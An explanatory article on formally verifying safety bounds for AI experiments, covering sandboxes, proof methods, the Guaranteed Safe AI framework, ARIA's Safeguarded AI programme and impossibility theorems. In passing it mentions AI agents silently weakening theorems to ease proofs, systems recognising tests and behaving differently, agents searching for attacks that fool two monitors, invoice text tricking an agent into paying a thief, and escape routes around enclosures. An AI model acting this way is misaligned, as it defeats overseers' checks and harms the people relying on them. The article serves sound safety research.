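# Formal verification of safety bounds on AI experiments and simulation environments

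## What a proof about an AI experiment is

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Its best-known successes are proofs about an operating system kernel and a C compiler. An AI experiment is a training run, an evaluation or an agent test that developers carry out before or apart from ordinary use. The property to be proved about an experiment is usually a safety bound, which is a limit on the AI system's actions, its effects, the resources it consumes or the probability that it does harm. Some researchers want to require a machine-checked proof of such bounds before anyone runs a risky experiment.

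Many of these experiments involve agents, which are AI systems that work in steps. A language model picks an action, such as running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Testers can't predict every command, so they run the commands in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can affect. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement, used in the institute's testing framework, Inspect. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the tested system requests. Testers choose how tightly to restrict the agent's tools and its access to the host machine and the network.

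A simulation environment is software that stands in for the real world while an AI system acts in it and is measured. It often runs on the same machine as a sandbox but has a different job. For example, a fake bank that accepts payment orders is a simulation environment, while the barrier that keeps the agent's programs away from real banks is a sandbox.

### The running example

For example, developers might test an agent on a bookkeeping task for one day. The agent is allowed to read files in one folder, call three tools and take at most 1,000 steps, but not to access the outside network. `read_file` returns the contents of a file, `run_python` runs a program the agent has written, and `pay` sends an order to a simulated bank. Each tool call counts as a step.

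Limits of this sort are routine. UK AISI documents settings that cap the time and the number of messages in an Inspect evaluation. Inspect also blocks network access by writing `network_mode: none` into the configuration it generates for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that a tester's custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely. If that configuration omits the setting, Docker's default gives the container outbound internet access. Even with the setting in place, the code of a custom tool can still reach the internet because it runs outside the container. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, warns users of its own platform that network isolation differs between sandbox providers and that they should verify it for the one they use.

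"The agent may not reach the outside network" is too ambiguous to prove as worded. It could mean that no process in the container can open an outside connection, or that no tool call can cause an outside connection from anywhere. With a badly written `pay` tool, the first could be true and the second false.

### System, environment and property

A running computer isn't a mathematical object, so a proof has to be about a description of it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a verification tool that takes a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$, and reports whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$. "Model" here means a mathematical description of how something can behave, not a language model.

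The specification is the precise statement of $\Phi$. For the step limit, it might say that a counter starts at 0, every tool call adds 1, and the counter is at most 1,000 in every state the system can reach. The environment model $E$ contains whatever the prover assumes about the surroundings. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, where $E$ might be a model of the operating system, and explains that engineers write $E$ down to make their assumptions explicit. A "yes" applies to the actual machine only as far as the machine behaves like $S$ and its surroundings behave like $E$.

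### A proof small enough to read in full

Suppose a program must store $n$ records of 16 bytes each, and computes $16 \times n$ to decide how much memory to reserve. It uses unsigned 32-bit integers, which range from 0 to $2^{32}-1$. If a product is too large to fit, the processor keeps only the remainder after division by $2^{32}$. This is called integer overflow. With $n = 2^{28}$, the true product is $2^{32}$ but the computed one is 0, so the program reserves no memory and then writes about 268 million records into memory that belongs to something else.

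MITRE's *CWE-190*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, shows the same error in OpenSSH 3.3, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH read a count from an incoming message and multiplied it by an element size of 4. A count of 1,073,741,824 ($2^{30}$) made the product wrap round to 0.

The property to prove is that the computed product equals the true one. With no limit on $n$ it is false, and $n = 2^{28}$ is a counterexample. Now assume $n \le 2^{28}-1$. Then

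$$16n \;\le\; 16\,(2^{28}-1) \;=\; 2^{32}-16 \;<\; 2^{32}.$$

The product is smaller than $2^{32}$, so taking the remainder leaves it unchanged and overflow is impossible. This completes the proof, which covers all 268,435,456 permitted values of $n$, including those that no user will ever enter.

In this case, a tester could cover them too. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs is itself a proof, and a modern processor can do 268 million multiplications in about a second. The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.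 Even if we count only which of its three tools the bookkeeping agent calls at each step, a run of 1,000 steps can go $3^{1000}$ ways, roughly a 1 followed by 477 zeros. Ten thousand uneventful test runs are good evidence about similar runs, while a proof covers every run the model allows, including those unlike any of the tests.

But the proof applies to the real program only if the model describes that program correctly. If the program uses signed integers, one of the 32 bits stores the sign, so the largest value drops to $2^{31}-1$ and the limit on $n$ has to drop to $2^{27}-1$. If the program instead adds 24 bytes for a header after multiplying, the theorem about the product is still true, but at the largest permitted $n$ the total is $2^{32}-16+24 = 2^{32}+8$, and the program reserves only 8 bytes.

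Even experts have overlooked the difference between mathematical integers and machine integers. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported a bug in a binary search (a method of finding an item in a sorted list) that the programmer Jon Bentley had proved correct in a textbook. The program finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. This works for mathematical integers, but with 32-bit signed integers the sum can overflow and turn negative once a list has about a billion elements. The error went unnoticed for two decades, and Bloch himself had put it into Java's standard library. Dijkstra's remedy was to state at the outset which properties of machine arithmetic a proof relies on. One of his example programs, which computes the remainder when $a$ is divided by $d$, needs exact integer arithmetic only between 0 and $2a$.

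The guarantee also depends on the limit being enforced. The proof shows that the product is correct *if* $n$ is at most $2^{28}-1$, so some piece of code has to reject larger counts before the multiplication. A check that compares the finished product with a memory quota would accept $n = 2^{28}$, because by then the product is 0. Similarly, the agent's 1,000-step limit has no effect unless some program counts the calls and refuses any beyond the limit, and the agent has no way to make an uncounted call.

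### Three ways to find a proof

Constraint solving searches for a counterexample to the property, such as an $n$ with $n \le 2^{28}-1$ and $16n \ge 2^{32}$. If the solver establishes that no such $n$ exists, the property holds. A SAT solver handles problems whose unknowns are all true-or-false values, while an SMT solver also handles integers, arrays and machine words. Solvers need no human guidance, but they handle only restricted classes of problem and may take impractically long.

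Model checking takes a model that defines all of a system's possible executions and checks the property against every one, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes it. For the step limit, a model with a counter from 0 to 1,000 and a flag for "running" or "stopped" has about 2,000 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. If the model checker finds a violation, it can usually show the sequence of events that leads there. The difficulty is that the number of states grows quickly as the model records more detail. If it also records which of 20 files the agent has opened, the 2,000 states become about 2 billion.

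In interactive theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language with the help of a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean. A single proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, it can cover every step limit $L$, not just 1,000, for software that adds 1 to a counter at each call and permits a call only while the counter is below $L$. The counter starts at 0, which is within the limit. If it is below $L$ before a call, it is at most $L$ afterwards. By induction, it never exceeds $L$, however long the run.

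Theorem proving used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). AI has reduced that labor. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in four days. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. But agents can also silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, according to the same essay. Kleppmann expects the hard part to become the specification, which means making sure that the property proved is the one people cared about.

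### The proof checker and the trusted base

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof's author doesn't need to be trusted, so an argument for containing AI systems can use a proof written by one. Checkers can still have bugs. One in Lean let through the bogus proof in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), so Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker is slightly too strong. Running the same proof through several checkers written by different people gives partial protection, and Lean (2026) lists implementations in C++, Rust and Lean itself.

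The checker is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply but is not itself proved. The trusted base also includes the specification, as well as the compiler, the operating system and the hardware unless those have been verified too.

An incident from April 2026 shows how much this can matter. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, and had proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another AI agent attacked the code with the theorems removed. Over 105 million trial runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the C++ code underneath every compiled Lean program. To create an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved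 $24 + n$ bytes, and when $n$ was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. A malicious zip file of 156 bytes could trigger the error. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The agent also crashed the part of the program that opens archives, which had no proofs and used a size written in the file's header without checking it.

This is about as good a result as verification can produce, yet an attacker still had two ways in. Both were outside what the theorems covered, which is where a reviewer of any such proof should expect to find problems.

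### Enclosure, neural network, simulated world

For the bookkeeping test there are three quite different things one might set out to prove, and each has its own $S$ and $E$.

One is a fact about the enclosure, the software and hardware between the agent and everything else. $S$ is the enclosure and $E$ is the agent, about which the proof can assume almost nothing. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the AI system as an empty procedure that may return any action of certain fixed kinds, and proves that the surrounding software produces only permitted effects whichever action is returned. The proof uses no property of the AI system, so it holds equally for a more capable or more devious one. It does assume effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect of the agent passes through the verified interface. It doesn't cover the sandbox, the operating system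 or the hardware. In the running example, a proof of this kind could show that the agent calls only its three tools and stops at 1,000 steps. Showing what a program does once `run_python` has started it would require facts about the layers below.

A proof can instead be about the neural network, the trained part of the agent that chooses the actions. $S$ is then the mathematical function that the network computes, and $E$ is a set of inputs. *Trustworthy AI* raises the possibility of verifying robustness, which means roughly that small changes to an input do not change the output much. For the bookkeeper, one might want to prove that the network never orders a payment above $1,000, whatever the files contain. This result would hold even if the enclosure failed, but it is much harder to prove because the files could contain almost any text. Nobody has a formula for "never attempts fraud",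 so a verifier can't yet check some of the properties people care about most. Training also changes the network, so a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one.

The last possibility is a fact about the simulated world. Here $S$ is the fake bank, $E$ is every sequence of orders that the agent might send, and the theorem might be that no sequence takes the account below zero. This theorem is only about the simulator's code. Applying it to a real bank requires showing separately that the real bank responds to orders in the same way, at least where overdrafts are concerned.

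None of these results implies another. An agent in a perfect enclosure can still empty the simulated account on its first step, and a Python program can copy the whole folder to the internet even if the simulated bank provably never goes into overdraft.

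## Choosing what to guarantee

Anyone verifying an experiment must decide what to prove, since a proof about the enclosure implies nothing about the network or the simulated world. Early proposals focused on isolation. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) proposed confining an AI system and restricting its communication channels. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Yampolskiy, addressed how to build containers secure enough for testing a highly capable system.

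Isolation can't be complete, because testers need to get information out of the test environment. In the bookkeeping test, they want to see which payments the agent orders, and they let it run its own programs. Each open channel needs a rule about what may pass through it. More recent proposals differ in which rules they use and how strong a proof they require.

### Proof against a superhuman adversary

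Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that only proof is sufficient. They expect AI systems to become at least as good at hacking as the best humans, and they want designs that stay safe even if some of those systems are hostile. Passing every test is weak evidence of safety against such an adversary, because the adversary will look for cases the testers missed. A proof rules out those cases, however clever the adversary is.

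Their argument that this is the *only* safe path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem), under which any statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof. Even the largest computer has finitely many states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

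For a finite machine, the middle step doesn't need Gödel. A model checker that went through every reachable state would either find a bad one or complete the proof. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 2,466 zeros, so a proof may exist but be far too long for anyone to find or check. A violation can also exist but be too hard to find, just as every encrypted file has a key that a thief guessing at random will never hit on. A missing proof therefore doesn't always mean there is a flaw that someone can exploit.

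For ordinary software bugs, though, the evidence so far supports the last step of the argument. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British research funding agency, gives two examples involving models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Claude Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

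Tegmark and Omohundro propose a large extension of proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving machine runs the program only if the proof passes a check. An AI system may write the program and the proof but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the same check into hardware, so that graphics processors don't run uncertified AI programs and DNA synthesisers don't operate without a proof of safety. They consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect networks to discover useful algorithms and other AI tools to translate these into ordinary code that can be certified.

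This last part fits experiments badly, because the neural network is usually what the testers want to study. If they can't replace it with ordinary code, the proof has to be about the software around it. For the hardware part, Tegmark and Omohundro list as an open problem how to bound the error from treating a physical device as a computation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have already broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

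### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, turns the demand for proof into a framework with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

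The world model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. For example, nobody can predict what suppliers will write in their invoices, so a cautious model lets an invoice contain any text. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possible text.

Some specifications need no world model. "No order above $1,000 reaches the bank" is about the outputs of the `pay` tool, and a prover can establish it from the tool's code. "No supplier goes out of business because of a late payment" is about suppliers, so proving it requires a model of them. Critics question whether anyone can model the physical world well enough for such proofs.

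Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of their levels.

| Part | Near the bottom | In between | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: probabilistic causal models, fully audited by human experts | 5: no world model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
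| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | 3: handwritten rules for narrow properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be 0 |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at Level 8 or above as strong enough. A Level 8 verifier still samples, but after any finite time it can calculate how much remains uncovered.

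A high grade in one column can't make up for a low one in another. If the world model is a black-box simulator, even a Level 9 proof covers only what happens inside that simulator. An experimenter also doesn't need the top grade in every column. The bookkeeping agent's step limit is a very modest Level 3 specification, but it needs no world model and allows a Level 9 proof.

An imperfect world model weakens a proof by an amount that one can calculate, at least in a simple case. Suppose someone has proved that a system meets its specification for $n$ steps according to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

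$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, this comes to only about 90%. Keeping the chance of failure over the whole run below one in 10,000 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-7}$. Probably no one could measure the error of a model of human behaviour that precisely. A proof that needs no world model therefore has a large advantage for long runs.

Older confinement proposals mostly restricted the kinds of channel an AI system could use, whereas this framework requires a verifier to approve each output before it takes effect. The two approaches are compatible, and Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build and contain the AI system. They recommend starting with narrow targets that need no theory of harm, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited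 time.

### Absolute limits, probability bounds and resource caps

An absolute limit forbids an event in every run. The proof involves no probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how often the agent will misbehave. But software must be able to enforce the limit without judgment, which makes it blunt. A tool that rejects every order above $1,000 also rejects a legitimate one for $1,200. For some harms, no useful absolute limit exists. For example, an agent allowed to write freely to a person could mislead them, and the only way to rule this out completely is to forbid the writing.

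A probability bound accepts a small chance of harm. David Dalrymple, who led ARIA's research programme on the subject, set out the form he wanted in its founding document. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, contrasts it with ordinary evaluations, which estimate how often a model gives unsafe answers to a finite set of questions. His version is

$$\text{for every } C \text{ in } I:\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p,$$

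where $C$ is a starting condition and $I$ is an infinite family of plausible ones. The words "for every" make this much stronger than a bound on the average. Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 contains text that always tricks the agent into paying a thief. Averaged over all invoices, the probability of theft is $10^{-4}$. Given that particular invoice it is 1, so the agent fails Dalrymple's test for any useful $p$. This is the right verdict if the thief can choose which invoice to send.

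The definition of harm matters as much as the probability bound. In an example specification, Dalrymple requires a probability below $10^{-4}$ that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This excludes accidents that would have happened anyway, but a controller that does nothing to stop a preventable accident also meets the specification.

Testing alone can support a bound of $10^{-4}$ on the failure rate, provided that real conditions resemble the tested ones. If the true failure rate were that high, the chance of seeing no failure in 30,000 independent runs would be $(1-10^{-4})^{30000}$, or about 5%, so 30,000 clean runs support the bound with 95% confidence. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that it is hard to rule out that a system recognises the test environment and behaves differently in it. They also describe how engineers combine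 safeguards. If each of two monitors misses one attack in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same attack only one time in a million. This figure no longer holds when an agent searches for an attack that fools both monitors, because their failures are then not independent.

Small probabilities also accumulate. If a laboratory runs 10,000 independent experiments, each with a $10^{-4}$ chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A bound for a single run is therefore of little use without the planned number of runs.

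A resource cap is an absolute limit on what the agent can use, such as steps, time, memory or money, not on the harm it can do. Caps are the easiest limits to specify, since a counter is enough. But a cap on steps limits the damage only if there is also a limit on the damage per step. If each of 1,000 steps can order at most one payment of at most $1,000, the total can't exceed $1 million. Without the limit on payments, the agent could order a billion-dollar payment in its first step. And one call to `run_python` could start a program that sends thousands of orders, so the $1 million limit holds only if that program can't reach the bank except through the tool whose calls are counted.

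Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period means less behaviour to verify. They warn that shutting down isn't always safe, since a self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller on the road. Most software experiments are easier to stop safely, because the testers can halt them at any moment and lose only the results.

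### What ARIA set out to build, and what it builds now

The largest of these proposals is Safeguarded AI, to which ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gave £59 million as one of its own programmes. The original plan was for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another AI agent's actions and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to build it by adapting existing frontier models. Some would help experts write world models and specifications, others would search for proofs, and a modified form of training would produce networks that are easy to verify. The first demonstrations were to be in areas such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

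Dalrymple also had a political aim, a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that rival developers could all have reason to accept this restriction, if the path to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work, and had offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled this part before choosing a winner. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought many of the required abilities would soon "come online" without a dedicated team.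 He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants.

This is a good reason not to fund proof search, which AI companies were improving anyway. It's a weaker reason not to fund training networks that are easy to verify. Companies train their models to be capable, and greater capability alone doesn't make a network easier to verify.

The programme next dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Open availability undercuts the gatekeeper more directly than the pace of progress does, because a gatekeeper restrains only those who go through it, and an attacker with open access to a dangerous model has no reason to.

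Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change of direction to the speed of frontier AI and the fading prospect of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. ARIA has moved the £18 million to verification tools meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified software, and the thesis names cybersecurity as the first application. An earlier ARIA page described the programme's aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI", while the current one describes using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

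ARIA stopped before anyone had tried to build the complete gatekeeper system, so whether one could work remains an open question. The agency has not given up on guarantees about AI behaviour. Ammann's thesis still includes specifications that bound the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active theory project at Oxford on certifying AI agents "in the world".

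The new direction is closer to what a designer of verified experiments needs. ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call, issued in May 2026, asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and mentions both the software that runs AI models and "provably secure isolation boundaries". ARIA argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage over attackers, because networked code can interact with the outside in only a limited set of ways, and proving that it always behaves as specified would leave no vulnerabilities for an attacker to find.

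The argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", which excludes attacks through deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use. By ARIA's figures, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The exclusions matter for AI experiments too. For example, a proof about the container software wouldn't stop a tester from misconfiguring Docker by forgetting the setting that blocks the network.

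ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone, either. Its teams spend the first six weeks of each eight-week cycle building and verifying a component. An independent team then attacks it for a week, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing the next target. According to the call, the attackers are still necessary because a specification can be incomplete, the assumptions about attackers can leave out a real method of attack, and the trusted base can fail in use.

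### Do impossibility theorems rule this out?

Some well-known theorems seem to rule out formal verification of safety bounds. Under Rice's theorem (1953), no program can always decide correctly from an arbitrary program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none does.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They considered a containment program that decides, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm humans. Given an arbitrary program $T$, one can build a new program that first runs $T$ in a harmless simulation and then harms someone. The new program causes harm exactly when $T$ finishes, so the containment program could be used to decide whether $T$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can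 decide this for every $T$.

The argument is valid, but it depends on strong assumptions. The judge must always reach a correct answer, for every program. The programs must have unlimited memory, because with finite memory the question can be answered in principle, even if doing so would take impractically long. The harmful step must also be possible. If the program runs in an enclosure that blocks the harmful action, it does no harm whether $T$ finishes or not, so we cannot use the construction to determine which.

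Rice's theorem makes an exception for trivial properties, which leads to the same conclusion. "Never sends a payment above $1,000" is a non-trivial property of programs in general, but it is trivial for programs whose only route to the bank is a tool that refuses such payments, because all of them have it. Moon and Varshney's containment proof relies on this when it allows the AI system to return any action. Likewise, no program can decide for every Python script whether it will finish, but a timer can stop any script after 60 seconds.

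A newer result concerns the verifier itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. They give each word a special meaning:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

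In the simplest version of the proof, a system $A$ judges whether programs always finish, and $A$ always gives an answer. Consider a program $G$ that runs $A$ on $G$ itself. If the answer is "finishes", $G$ loops forever. On any other answer, $G$ stops immediately. A safe system can't answer "finishes", because that would make the answer false. So $A$ gives some other answer, and $G$ stops. People who trust $A$ can follow this reasoning to prove that $G$ finishes, but $A$ can never give that answer, so $A$ isn't an AGI in the defined sense.

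"Safe" here means something close to what verification researchers call soundness, rather than the absence of harm. A tool is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the model. The theorem implies that a sound, trusted verifier must leave undecided some programs that a person could decide. Testers can accept this, because when the verifier returns "don't know" they can redesign the experiment or not run it. The program that causes the problem is also unusual, because it runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of the result, which a step counter would not need to do.

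Panigrahy and Sharan point out that looser definitions of safety and trust could escape the result and still be useful in practice. But moving from certainty to probability isn't enough, because they prove a similar limitation for systems that only have to state well-calibrated probabilities. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has presented another Gödel-style proof to support continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

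None of these theorems rules out a proof about a particular program that someone designed to be provable. With proof-carrying code, the machine checks the proof that comes with a program and rejects any program without a valid one, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The proof checker can be small, and Tegmark and Omohundro mention one just 300 lines long. The drawback is that the machine also rejects safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

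Another way around the problem is to check actions one at a time, which works even when the controller is a neural network that nobody understands. In a design that Dalrymple discusses, a verifier must confirm before each action that a simple backup controller would still be very likely to return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once, and it can still recover because the verifier confirmed this one step earlier. By induction, the system always has a way back to safety, up to the small probability of failure that the check allows. In the bookkeeping test, the backup might cancel all pending payments and stop the agent. This works only if payments can still be cancelled until the next check, and once money has left a real bank account, there may be no safe state to return to.

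## Writing the safety bound as a specification

Before anyone can prove that the bookkeeping test is safe, the developers have to decide which events would be unsafe, describe those events in terms that the model of the system contains, and state who or what might try to cause them.

### The bookkeeper's limits as conditions

Moon and Varshney write a safety policy as a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on each step of a run, where $s$ is the state before the step, $a$ is the action the agent requests, $e$ is the event the software produces in response, and $s'$ is the state afterwards. If the software refuses the request, $e$ is "nothing". The policy restricts only what the software does, so the agent can request anything without violating it.

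For the bookkeeper, the state can be as simple as a counter called `steps`. The policy might be that four conditions hold in every step of every run:

- If the event is a file read, the file is inside the folder `/books`.
- If the event is a payment order, the amount is positive and at most $1,000, and the order goes to the simulated bank.
- The event is never a connection to the outside network.
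- If `steps` is below 1,000 before the step, it is exactly one higher afterwards. Otherwise the event is "nothing" and the state stays the same.

Writing the conditions formally forces decisions that the English version left open. "Inside the folder" has to depend on where a path leads, because `/books/../payroll` starts with the right name but leads out of the folder. Without the word "positive", an order for minus 5,000 dollars would be within the limit, and badly written bank software might carry it out as a transfer in the other direction. The last condition also counts refused calls, so the agent can't keep trying forbidden ones all day.

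### The threat model

A threat model states who or what may act against the system, and with which powers. For the bookkeeping test, it might look like this:

| Who or what | Powers the proof must allow for | Limits the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Any tool call with any arguments, in any order, and any Python program | No route to the outside except through the three tools |
| People who write invoices | Any text in the files | No access to the test machine |
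| Other programs on the machine | Heavy use of memory and processor time | No ability to change the tools' code |
| The testers | Mistakes in the task description | No mistakes in the sandbox configuration |

Every entry in the right-hand column leaves out a kind of failure, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, if an agent finds a fourth route to the outside, that doesn't refute the proof.

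Developers often leave the threat model vague, even in systems based on careful mathematics. SecureDNA lets makers of synthetic DNA check orders against a secret database of hazards, and cryptographers had proved theorems about its underlying method. But Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found no precise security goals in its documents. The documents mentioned a "semi-honest" model, in which every participant follows the protocol, and a "malicious" one, without making clear which applied where. Assuming an attacker who controls the network but can't break the encryption, Sherman and colleagues found that a protocol meant to confirm both parties' identities confirmed only one. The developers fixed this in a later version.

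Assuming that an AI agent tries to follow its instructions is much like assuming semi-honest participants. This assumption may be reasonable in ordinary use, but it would be circular in an experiment that tests whether the agent misbehaves.

### Boundary properties and properties of meaning

Software can check all four of the bookkeeper's conditions without any knowledge of bookkeeping. Moon and Varshney call such properties "boundary-enforceable" because one can express them in terms of actions, events and the system's state. Rules against sending data to an unapproved address, deleting files or tampering with the monitoring software also qualify. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method because these depend on what the agent's output means.

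Whether an order is fraudulent also depends on its meaning. An order for $900 to pay a genuine invoice can be identical to one that pays a forged invoice, so no condition on the amount and the payee can allow one and forbid the other. A tester can add a condition that can be checked at the boundary, such as requiring each order to match a purchase that a person approved beforehand. The proof then covers the matching, but the approver has to judge whether the purchase is legitimate. This rule blocks legitimate payments that nobody has approved yet, and it still allows fraud if the approver was fooled.

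### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Harm to human health is the hardest case in this debate. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof of safety from DNA synthesisers to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus. AI systems would likewise produce biochemical designs only if the designs were "provably safe for humans".

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, objected to this in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nobody can write the specification, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Predicting the effects of a new molecule would also take quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds thought the proposal would require about "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". More generally, Hatfield-Dodds argued that even with a world model and a specification, someone still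 has to show that they match reality, and would rather have researchers spend the time directly on threat modelling.

Proponents reply that the machine wouldn't have to judge what is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues had similarly suggested synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. "The ordered sequence is on the list" is a boundary property, which software can check by comparing text. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends such simplifications in general, since a safety argument often needs only a bound, not an exact prediction.

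The reply makes the proposal feasible, but the result is no longer "provably safe for humans", because a proof about a list can't show that the board chose well. A list of permitted sequences also blocks every harmless sequence that nobody has reviewed, which would be a serious obstacle for researchers who design new ones, while a list of hazards lets through any hazard that nobody has listed. Microsoft describes a project, published in 2025, in which AI-designed candidates for toxic proteins could pass existing screening, which has since become more robust.

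Sherman and colleagues formulated provable goals for SecureDNA: the database and the orders stay secret, the synthesiser gets a valid answer about whether an order is in the database, and only authorised customers get exemptions. None of these goals is about health. People can disagree even about goals like these. When Sherman and colleagues reported a weakness in the database's secrecy, the SecureDNA team answered that this goal wasn't very important, but Sherman and colleagues thought it was. A proof could not have settled that disagreement. Fedorin (2026) points out in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification fits its purpose is a separate question from whether a program meets it, and isn't a purely technical one.

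### How specifications go wrong

The simplest error is to omit a condition that everyone took for granted. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function that should pick a shortest list from a collection. An AI-written specification required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection, so a program that made up a list of that length would satisfy it. An unnecessary assumption can do as much damage as a missing condition. A proof about the bookkeeper that assumes no invoice is longer than 10,000 characters doesn't cover longer invoices.

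A specification can also use an abstraction that leaves out details that matter. Suppose the model represents a call to `run_python` as the single event "a program started". All four of the bookkeeper's conditions then hold in the model even if the program reads the payroll, because the model contains no event for that file read. Barke and Murali (2026) note in *Agents as Software* that the same run can be summarised in different event logs, and that monitors reading those logs may give different results on whether the agent broke a rule.

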